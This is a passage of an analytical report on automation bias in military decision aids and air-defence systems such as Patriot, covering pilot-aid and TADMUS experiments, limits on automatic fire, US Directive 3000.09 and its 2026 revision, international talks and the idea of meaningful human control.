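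Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had the status display and nine had the command display. The aids were right 70% of the time. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of the cases where it was right and 89% of the cases where it was wrong.

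If those rates hold for all the approaches with ice, the aids did more harm than good. At 70% reliability, the average stall rate with an aid is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%. An aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

These stall rates combine the two displays. The fuller report by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), found that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display. A pilot given a command doesn't have to work out the action from a diagnosis, and so has one less chance to notice that the diagnosis is wrong. But with either display, pilots given wrong information did worse than the unaided group, so replacing commands with diagnoses is only a partial remedy.

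Patriot's "missile" label was formally a diagnosis, but the rules of engagement made it close to a command. In the Tornado's case, a display that also showed the evidence could have shown operators that the label rested partly on the missing IFF reply, and that the battery had no Mode 1 codes with which to query the aircraft again.

Bragg and colleagues suggest using commands in emergencies that need an immediate response, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer status displays when a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has more time. Air defence often fits both cases, because a crew may have only seconds to decide and a mistake either way can kill people. The advice is easier to apply to each kind of target separately. A ballistic missile leaves little time to read the evidence, whereas a slower track that might be an airliner usually leaves some.

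### Showing confidence case by case

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time cannot tell which of its judgments to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence level.

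The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. A missile crew has less chance to correct itself this way, because it can reverse a launch only by destroying its own missile within seconds.

In an invented example, 100 tracks are labelled as missiles, but 20 of them are friendly aircraft. If shooting at a friendly aircraft is three times as bad as sparing a missile, a crew should fire only when the chance of a missile is above 75%. A crew that knows only the overall figure of 80% therefore fires at every track. A confidence display then splits the tracks into 60 with high confidence, of which 57 are missiles, and 40 with low confidence, of which 23 are missiles. The crew now holds fire on the low-confidence group, where the chance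 of a missile is about 58%. This spares 17 friendly aircraft but also 23 missiles.

The number of friendly aircraft shot at falls from 20 to 3, but the number of missiles that get through rises from 0 to 23. If each friendly aircraft shot at counts as three missiles getting through, the weighted total still falls from 60 to 32. The crew could reduce it further by using any spare time to check the doubtful tracks, which are only 40 of the 100.

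Displaying a confidence figure helps only if the figure is lower when the system is wrong. A figure calculated from the same data as the label may stay high when the label is wrong, which is when the crew most needs a warning. The Soviet computer in 1983 rated its false alarm as highly reliable, and the false track near Karbala reportedly looked very credible. In such cases, a confidence display would have made operators more likely to accept the error.

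### TADMUS and the weighing of evidence

After the Vincennes shootdown, Congress funded a Navy research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers built a new display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the two people who decide whether to fire, and developed training for the wider team.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) began with how such officers think. In 87% of the exchanges about understanding a situation, officers matched what they saw to something familiar. In 12% they built a story to explain events that did not fit. In tests with existing equipment, officers made errors much like those on the Vincennes. They confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a threat despite new information.

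The designers decided against automating the judgement. They put data the ship already had into forms that were easier to read:

- A track profile drew the aircraft's height and distance over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's.
- A response manager showed the planned actions for that kind of track, when to take them and which ones the crew had already taken.
- A "basis for assessment" panel listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, along with the assumptions needed to accept it.

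An officer using the profile could tell that an aircraft was climbing without having to remember its earlier altitudes. The panel might show that calling an aircraft a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon, an assumption that a friendly fighter could check.

Eight expert teams then tested an early version in a simulator. Each team ran two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the new display alongside its usual equipment, and two without it.

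| Measure | Effect of adding the new display |
|---|---|
| Most important contacts identified, early and midway | Significantly more |
| Most important contacts identified, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning aircraft or pointing a weapon radar at them | No difference |
| Messages to clarify the situation | Significantly fewer |

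The results are encouraging because the display helped crews defend themselves sooner, whereas a remedy that only made officers hesitant would have delayed them. But none of these measures covers mistaken shots at friendly or civilian aircraft. Officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent such shots, though their opinion is weaker support than a measured reduction would be.

The experiment also tested the display as a whole, so it cannot show how much the panel contributed. Both officers spent more time on the track summary, the profile and the response manager. They valued the panel mainly when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

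The test did help the designers find a mistake. One panel compared each track with the profile of known threats, but the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. Hawley complains that the Pentagon usually learns such things too late, because it fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until a system is nearly complete, when there is rarely money or time to redesign it. Testing rough versions with experienced crews takes time during development, but it does not slow crews during an engagement.

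### Teaching crews when to question themselves

TADMUS also produced a method for training officers to criticise their own assessments. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, based it partly on interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. In their model an officer first recognises a familiar pattern, such as a fast, low aircraft coming from an unfriendly country. The officer then builds a story around it and looks for three kinds of weakness:

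1. A gap, where the evidence says nothing about the main question. A track's speed may show that it is military without showing that it is hostile.
2. A conflict, as when the aircraft is heading for the ship but flying slowly, like a routine patrol.
3. A doubtful assumption. A turn towards the ship suggests an attack only if the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

The officer can respond by collecting more data, recalling other knowledge or changing an assumption. The officer uses a "quick test" to decide how long to continue. Further thought is worthwhile if the delay is acceptable, the situation is uncertain or unfamiliar, and a mistake would be serious. Otherwise the officer should act on the best story available.

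By this test, the people who approved old targets in Iran had good reason to keep thinking. The Patriot crew facing the Tornado had less reason, because they believed a missile was about a minute away. The test depends on an accurate estimate of the time left, and a false missile track can also make that estimate wrong by showing a false time of impact.

Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a confidence figure is enough. A crew can't picture or plan for something that is 70% hostile and 30% not. Nor can they tell from a single number whether the doubt comes from missing data or conflicting evidence, which call for different responses. This is a good reason to show the evidence beside the number, but not to remove the number, which a busy crew can use to decide which tracks to examine first.

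Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), report that earlier experiments had shown benefits from the training and the display separately. They planned a final test of the two together, comparing eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours, so they cut it to 5½. Two and a half hours covered decision skills, half an hour covered teamwork, and the rest was for practice scenarios.

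In one type of scenario, the rules required a crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In waters as narrow as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft could come within weapons range before leaving that airspace. Instructors paused the replay at that point so that the team could agree how to handle it next time. By June 1999 only four teams had completed the experiment. Its design also made it impossible to tell whether an improvement came from the display, the training or the extra practice.

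### Hard cases and wary organisations

Hawley wants Patriot crews to practise on hard cases because, he argues, rote drills make crews brittle in the same way as the computer's rules. Practice with false tracks should teach crews what to look up and how long that takes. Hawley also warns that the extreme situations that most need a skilled human are the hardest to reproduce in simulators, as Patriot's false tracks were before the 2003 invasion.

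If half the missile classifications in an exercise are false, crews may learn to expect the same in war and hold fire too often. Instructors could vary the proportion and tell crews what intelligence suggests for each scenario. They could also score missed missiles along with friendly losses, since a crew scored only on friendly losses could get a perfect score by never firing.

A unit's daily habits also have to reinforce its training. Hawley recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, a term the management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use for groups that perform consistently well in complex and unpredictable conditions. His examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their members pay close attention to detail and try to catch small errors before they grow, an attitude he calls "intelligent wariness". In a Patriot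 battalion this might mean reporting every false track to neighbouring units, or telling each new watch which equipment has been failing. Both would have helped in cases described above without taking any time during an engagement.

Hawley says that Army Patriot units did not meet the standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He admits that people struggle to stay wary indefinitely, and that several of these organisations had to create subcultures that put them at odds with the larger institutions around them.

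There is little evidence that other units could copy these organisations' success. Researchers chose them because they had performed well, and their habits may only partly explain that performance. Controllers and deck crews also handle real aircraft every day and soon see the results of their work, while an air-defence crew may never face a real missile. Lapses can occur even on a flight deck, as they did on the Truman before its arresting cable failed in May 2025.

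### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues proposed two tools against automation bias in 2026, both adapted from earlier work. One, the reflection machine, questions the operator before the operator acts on a recommendation. It might ask why the system made the recommendation, what else could explain the data, or what the operator has overlooked. Pim Haselager and colleagues had described reflection machines for medical software in 2024.

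A defeater is a signal that gives a reason to doubt the output. The idea comes from Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman's 2025 framework; Buijsman also co-wrote the 2026 article. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind a label. In the Tornado case, it could have warned that the battery lacked Mode 1 codes. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer. It could have shown that the track also fitted the published descent into Ali Al Salem, if someone had loaded that procedure into the computer. The TADMUS evidence panel served a similar purpose 30 years earlier, and it remains better tested in a military setting than either of the new tools.

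The 2026 article is a philosophical argument and reports no trial. It cites research suggesting that prompts for reflection can strengthen critical thinking, and projects exploring such prompts in medicine and public safety. None of this shows that a weapon crew would reject more wrong labels while still accepting the right ones.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explaining automated suggestions did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong ones, and sometimes led them to accept more of them. A plausible explanation can make a wrong label more convincing. Defeaters may avoid this problem because they are reasons to doubt the label, but they can cause a different problem if they appear too often.

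Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 missile labels are wrong, and that a defeater appears for 90% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. The label is then right in 190 of the 235 cases where a defeater appears. An operator who learns this may start to dismiss these warnings, as senior officers reportedly dismissed alerts about old target data before the strike on Minab. But a warning is still informative, because it raises the chance that the label is wrong from 5% to about 19%. That justifies another check if there is time. Without time for one, holding fire makes sense only if shooting a friend is more than about four times as bad as failing to shoot down a missile.

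Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters could overload people, and that answering a reflection machine could become another formality. They suggest questions that are hard to predict and that depend on the operator's previous answers. Such questions would be harder to click through but would also take longer to answer, and they concede that operators need at least some time to reflect when using these tools. The tools are therefore better suited to reviewing a list of buildings than to responding to a missile alarm.

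### What recent military trials measured

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH to test AI support for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. After the first experiment, held in April, an Air Force colonel said machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time" and improve decision quality, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. In the second, according to the U.S. Department of War, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

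That is about 300 solutions per problem. At five seconds each, a person would need 25 minutes for one problem and more than eight hours for all 20. The number of options is therefore weak evidence of whether the managers could recognise a bad one. To measure that, researchers would have to insert wrong recommendations and compare managers who had an explanation, a confidence score or a compulsory check with managers who had none of these. No public trial with military users in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

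In the West Point experiment of May 2025, cadets gave more weight to the extensively tested adviser, even though its advice was no more accurate than the other's. They were relying on a signal that was useless in that setting, which is a reason to check that a confidence score is accurate before displaying it.

Trials should also record when people stop using the aid. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the tool off before it could help. Operators could easily do the same with an aid that interrupts too often.

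### When there is no time for a check

All the checks described so far could fail in a mass missile attack. Suppose 20 missiles approach and the crew has 60 seconds to engage them. If examining each track takes 15 seconds, one operator can examine four, and a second operator working separately raises the total to eight. The other 12 missiles get through if the system waits for approval. For this reason, even Hawley considers a high level of automation clearly necessary in such an attack.

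The objection is correct about checks on individual tracks, but a crew could still check the attack as a whole. A single check of another sensor for missile launches would cover all 20 tracks. American officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 this way, although they had minutes to do it.

Commanders can also decide in advance where, when and against what the automatic mode may fire. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on military teams that assigns moral decisions to the stage of an operation when someone has the time, authority and information to make them. For a mass attack, that stage is before the first missile appears. A limit's usefulness then depends on the information it relies on.

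| Automatic fire allowed only | What the limit relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Against tracks labelled as ballistic missiles | The computer's label | The batteries near Karbala had this setting when the false track appeared |
| Against tracks above a set speed | The radar's measurement of speed | It would exclude a correctly measured jet, but perhaps not a false echo |
| When many missiles appear at once | The number of tracks | Echo Battery's screens showed 15 missiles that were probably friendly aircraft |
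| In airspace closed to friendly aircraft | Pilots and planners keeping to the plan | An aircraft that is damaged, lost or short of fuel may enter anyway |
| After a launch warning from outside | A separate sensor and a working data link | The other sensor may miss short-range missiles |

The first and third limits offer little protection against misclassification, despite looking strict, because they depend on the same labels that may be wrong. The fourth is the strongest protection for friendly aircraft, because it works even if the computer mislabels every object. However, it forces aircraft to fly longer routes or wait to land, and a base that needs protection from missiles is often the place they need to reach.

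Combining limits that rely on different information would protect aircraft better than any single limit, but each added condition makes the system more likely to hold fire against a real missile. Commanders could reduce that risk by requiring the label plus either closed airspace or an outside warning. They could also make the automatic mode expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it, so that a setting chosen for one attack isn't still active when friendly aircraft return.

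## Rules that require human judgment over weapons

Policy can also limit when a weapon may fire by itself. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many of its requirements concern problems that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns nine years before it was issued.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

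The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator can stop an engagement, the weapon is still autonomous but "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous one in semi-automatic mode. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets, provided that the operator decides which to engage, and the definition is still met if the crew approves every label without reading it.

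The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an Army colonel working on counter-drone weapons who believed in 2021 that such approval was required. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the aircraft experiments and ran the Pentagon's office for this policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

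The other requirements are more specific:

- The armed services must test weapons under realistic conditions, test them again after changes, and monitor whether new conditions call for more testing.
- The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and must review that training periodically so that crews and commanders understand the system's limits.
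- An engagement must stay within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If it can't, the system must stop or ask for further input.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Patriot and Aegis fit that description well. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the rules on testing, interfaces and training still apply. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

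The exemption depends on a weapon's intended target, so the risk that it will hit a friendly aircraft by mistake does not bring it back under review. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through it, and the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on particular weapons.

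### The directive applied to the Patriot shootdowns

| Requirement | Failure in 2003 | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing and later monitoring | Tests had shown misclassified tracks, and batteries had seen false missiles | Probably, if someone had to act on the results |
| An interface that shows what the system will do | The director near Karbala ordered launchers to ready, and one fired | Yes, if Hawley is right that the director did not mean to fire |
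| Training in the system's limits | Crews learned to trust Patriot and practised by rote | Yes, unless certification was a formality |
| Use consistent with testing and training | Automatic operation became routine despite early guidance against it | Possibly, but the Army could have certified the new practice |
| Engagements that match the operator's intention, or stop | The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the Hornet | Perhaps for the Hornet, but the Tornado's attackers intended to hit that track |
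| Human judgment over the use of force | The Tornado crew believed the label and probably approved the shot | No |
| Senior review | The classification criteria were too broad | No, because Patriot would probably be exempt |

The interface rule applies most clearly. A console that warned "a launcher will fire as soon as it is ready" would have met the requirement to distinguish the system's actions from the operator's. But commanders had improvised the standby procedure only days earlier, after losing the Tornado, and nobody could have redesigned the console in that time. Read strictly, the rule on tested use might even have forbidden the procedure, leaving the batteries in automatic mode without a second check.

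The directive would have done less to protect the Tornado. It counts "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, so designers would have had to consider a battery without its data link. It does not cover the aircraft's dead transponder or approach routes planned without regard to the battery's position. The services must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive does not require them to avoid all risk by never firing. That is sensible, because missed missiles are also dangerous. But the directive gives no figure for acceptable levels, so two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties could be judged acceptable or unacceptable, depending on who decides.

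People may also fail to follow a requirement. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials for three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials for four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The survey concerned a 2021 memo rather than Directive 3000.09, and ten projects out of more than 300 may not be typical. But the directive requires similar monitoring, and that is the safeguard most likely to have made Patriot's false tracks more widely known.

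### The revision ordered in 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. On 16 September, Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the Pentagon's policy.

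The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Under this definition, operators must be able to stop an action but need not approve it first. Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 arguably met the definition, since the crew could watch an engagement and stop it.

The military's targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans now initiate them, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical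 decisions. This response can be consistent with the doctrine, which describes future systems.

Congress has considered putting some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill stresses human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility". The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

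Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened reviews of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should now take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. There is a good argument for faster reviews, because the soldiers at Tower 22 had no system that could shoot down a drone. But whether it is safe to skip a repeat review depends largely on what counts as the same use, as Patriot's reuse of Safeguard logic showed.

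The directive also may not cover software such as Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon. Under the current text, the rules on testing and interfaces might apply only to the missile fired at the target, but a revision that adopted this view would make them apply to the software, where a wrong label first appears.

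### The UN talks, the US and China, and the EU

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic noted in 2023 that the countries investing most heavily in them, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, had consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement. The talks work by consensus, so any government can block a text. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons.

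Drafts that the group's chair circulated in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They proposed limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and listed reducing automation bias among the precautions states should take. The limits are more useful because an outsider can check whether a commander set them. The duty to reduce bias is harder to enforce unless it comes with a test of whether operators reject wrong labels.

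Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). That phrase covers AI in general and does not define control.

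The American and Chinese governments made a narrower and firmer commitment earlier, in November 2024, when their separate accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording is weaker, even if both governments accept it, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without making it. The director's involvement near Karbala did not prevent the launch that killed Lieutenant White.

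The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for civilian systems. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses whether people qualify for loans, to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard or override the output. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as army software that marks people as militants.

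Extending Article 14 to weapons might achieve less than its wording suggests. Making operators aware of over-acceptance is a weak remedy, since a warning barely reduced people's errors in the first phase of the cell-sorting experiment. For the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule is stronger, though Skitka's results with pairs of students suggest that the second person also needs separate evidence.

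### How a required human decision can protect people

A person may know things that the software doesn't account for. Alpha Battery's officers held fire after checking the flight data, and Echo Battery's did so because they no longer trusted the system. An automatic system would have needed someone to anticipate both situations and write rules for them.

Requiring human consent for each shot also limits the damage from a single software fault. In automatic mode, a bad classification rule can cause every battery with the same software to fire at every track that fits the rule. If each shot needs consent, the fault has to mislead a crew before each launch, and the first crew to notice it can warn the others. This is a strong argument for requiring consent even when crews catch only a minority of errors.

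But consent improves on automatic fire only if crews reject false labels often enough to justify the real missiles they let through. Let p be the chance that a "missile" label is right, a the share of false labels that the crew approves, and b the share of true ones. With C_F and C_M again the costs of shooting a friend and sparing a missile, requiring approval is better than firing at every labelled track if

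(1 − p)(1 − a) × C_F > p(1 − b) × C_M.

The left side is the harm the crew prevents by refusing false labels, and the right side is the harm it causes by refusing true ones. In a hypothetical case, the computer labels 80 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft as missiles. One crew examines the evidence, while another refuses one label in ten at random.

| | Crew that examines the evidence | Crew that refuses at random |
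|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft spared | 10 | 2 |
| Missiles let through | 4 | 8 |
| Labels refused in total | 14 | 10 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the first crew does better than automatic fire and the second does worse. Both crews satisfy a rule that a human must decide, and an inspector who counted only refusals would see little difference between them. The inspector would need an exercise with labels known to be false to tell them apart.

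### How approval can be empty

The rule that already covered Patriot did not require such a test. Hawley wrote in 2017 that air and missile defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control", which would mean the requirement already applied in 2003. He complains that nobody ever clearly defined it, so a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it, and that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. This is the best evidence against relying on a general requirement for human judgment, because both shootdowns happened while the Army had one.

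Hawley thinks the problem is more fundamental than a missing definition. Patriot-like systems are in what he calls a "dangerous middle ground" because they are too unreliable to run without people but automated enough that people struggle to intervene well. If he is right, a better definition would make failures easier to identify but would not enable crews to prevent them.

The same objection applies to AI targeting tools, on a larger scale. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Defense News. She doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. The 20-second reviews that an officer described for Lavender would have satisfied a rule requiring only human approval.

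Campaigners try to exclude such cases by demanding "meaningful human control". In a 2015 primer on the term, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, identified three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently made a conscious decision, but they lacked information about friendly aircraft and had been trained to trust the label. Their control was not meaningful by this standard, although it may well have been "positive".

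The American preference for "judgment" over "control" has a reasonable basis. A commander can exercise judgment by closing an area to friendly aircraft and then letting Patriot fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule that required a person to control every shot would forbid this, even in a mass attack. Some supporters of meaningful control would accept limits like the closed area in place of individual approvals, which narrows the disagreement. Neither term specifies how good the operator's information has to be. Requiring a person to decide is most valuable when that person has enough time and has evidence the software did not use; otherwise, the requirement mainly determines who is blamed.

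### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a technology they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light contributed to the operators' mistakes, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

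Her description fits two of the cases well: the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the tactical director near Karbala, and the lawsuit over White's death, in which Raytheon pointed to the Army's decisions. It fits the others less well. Officials cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody on the Vincennes faced discipline. Responsibility in those cases was shared so widely that no one bore much of it. The Gettysburg investigators blamed the captain most, but unlike a junior operator, he had the authority to prepare his watch for unreliable equipment.

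The main objection to Elish's argument is that people who expect no blame have less reason to hold back. Operators and commanders who can always say "the computer told me" may stop checking. Experiments give this some support, since students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy. Soldiers also have a duty not to attack people they know to be civilians, even when a system classifies those people as threats with high confidence.

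The objection does not justify blaming operators for things they could not have known. Blame encourages operators to check only when they are able to, and punishing a crew that had no data link would mostly make other crews afraid to fire. Responsibility should match what each person could have found out or changed. In the Tornado case, most of the responsibility falls on the people who set the classification criteria, wrote the training and deployed the battery without its communications equipment. The directive would require the services to certify the crew's training, so an investigator could ask who signed the certificate and on what evidence.

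That approach needs records, and the Pentagon has been losing some of its ability to keep them. Defense News reports that an inspector general's review in May 2026 found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform to manage the data. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the hearing that the military now has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike. The name on the approval may be the only evidence of responsibility if investigators can't reconstruct what the software recommended and what the reviewer saw.
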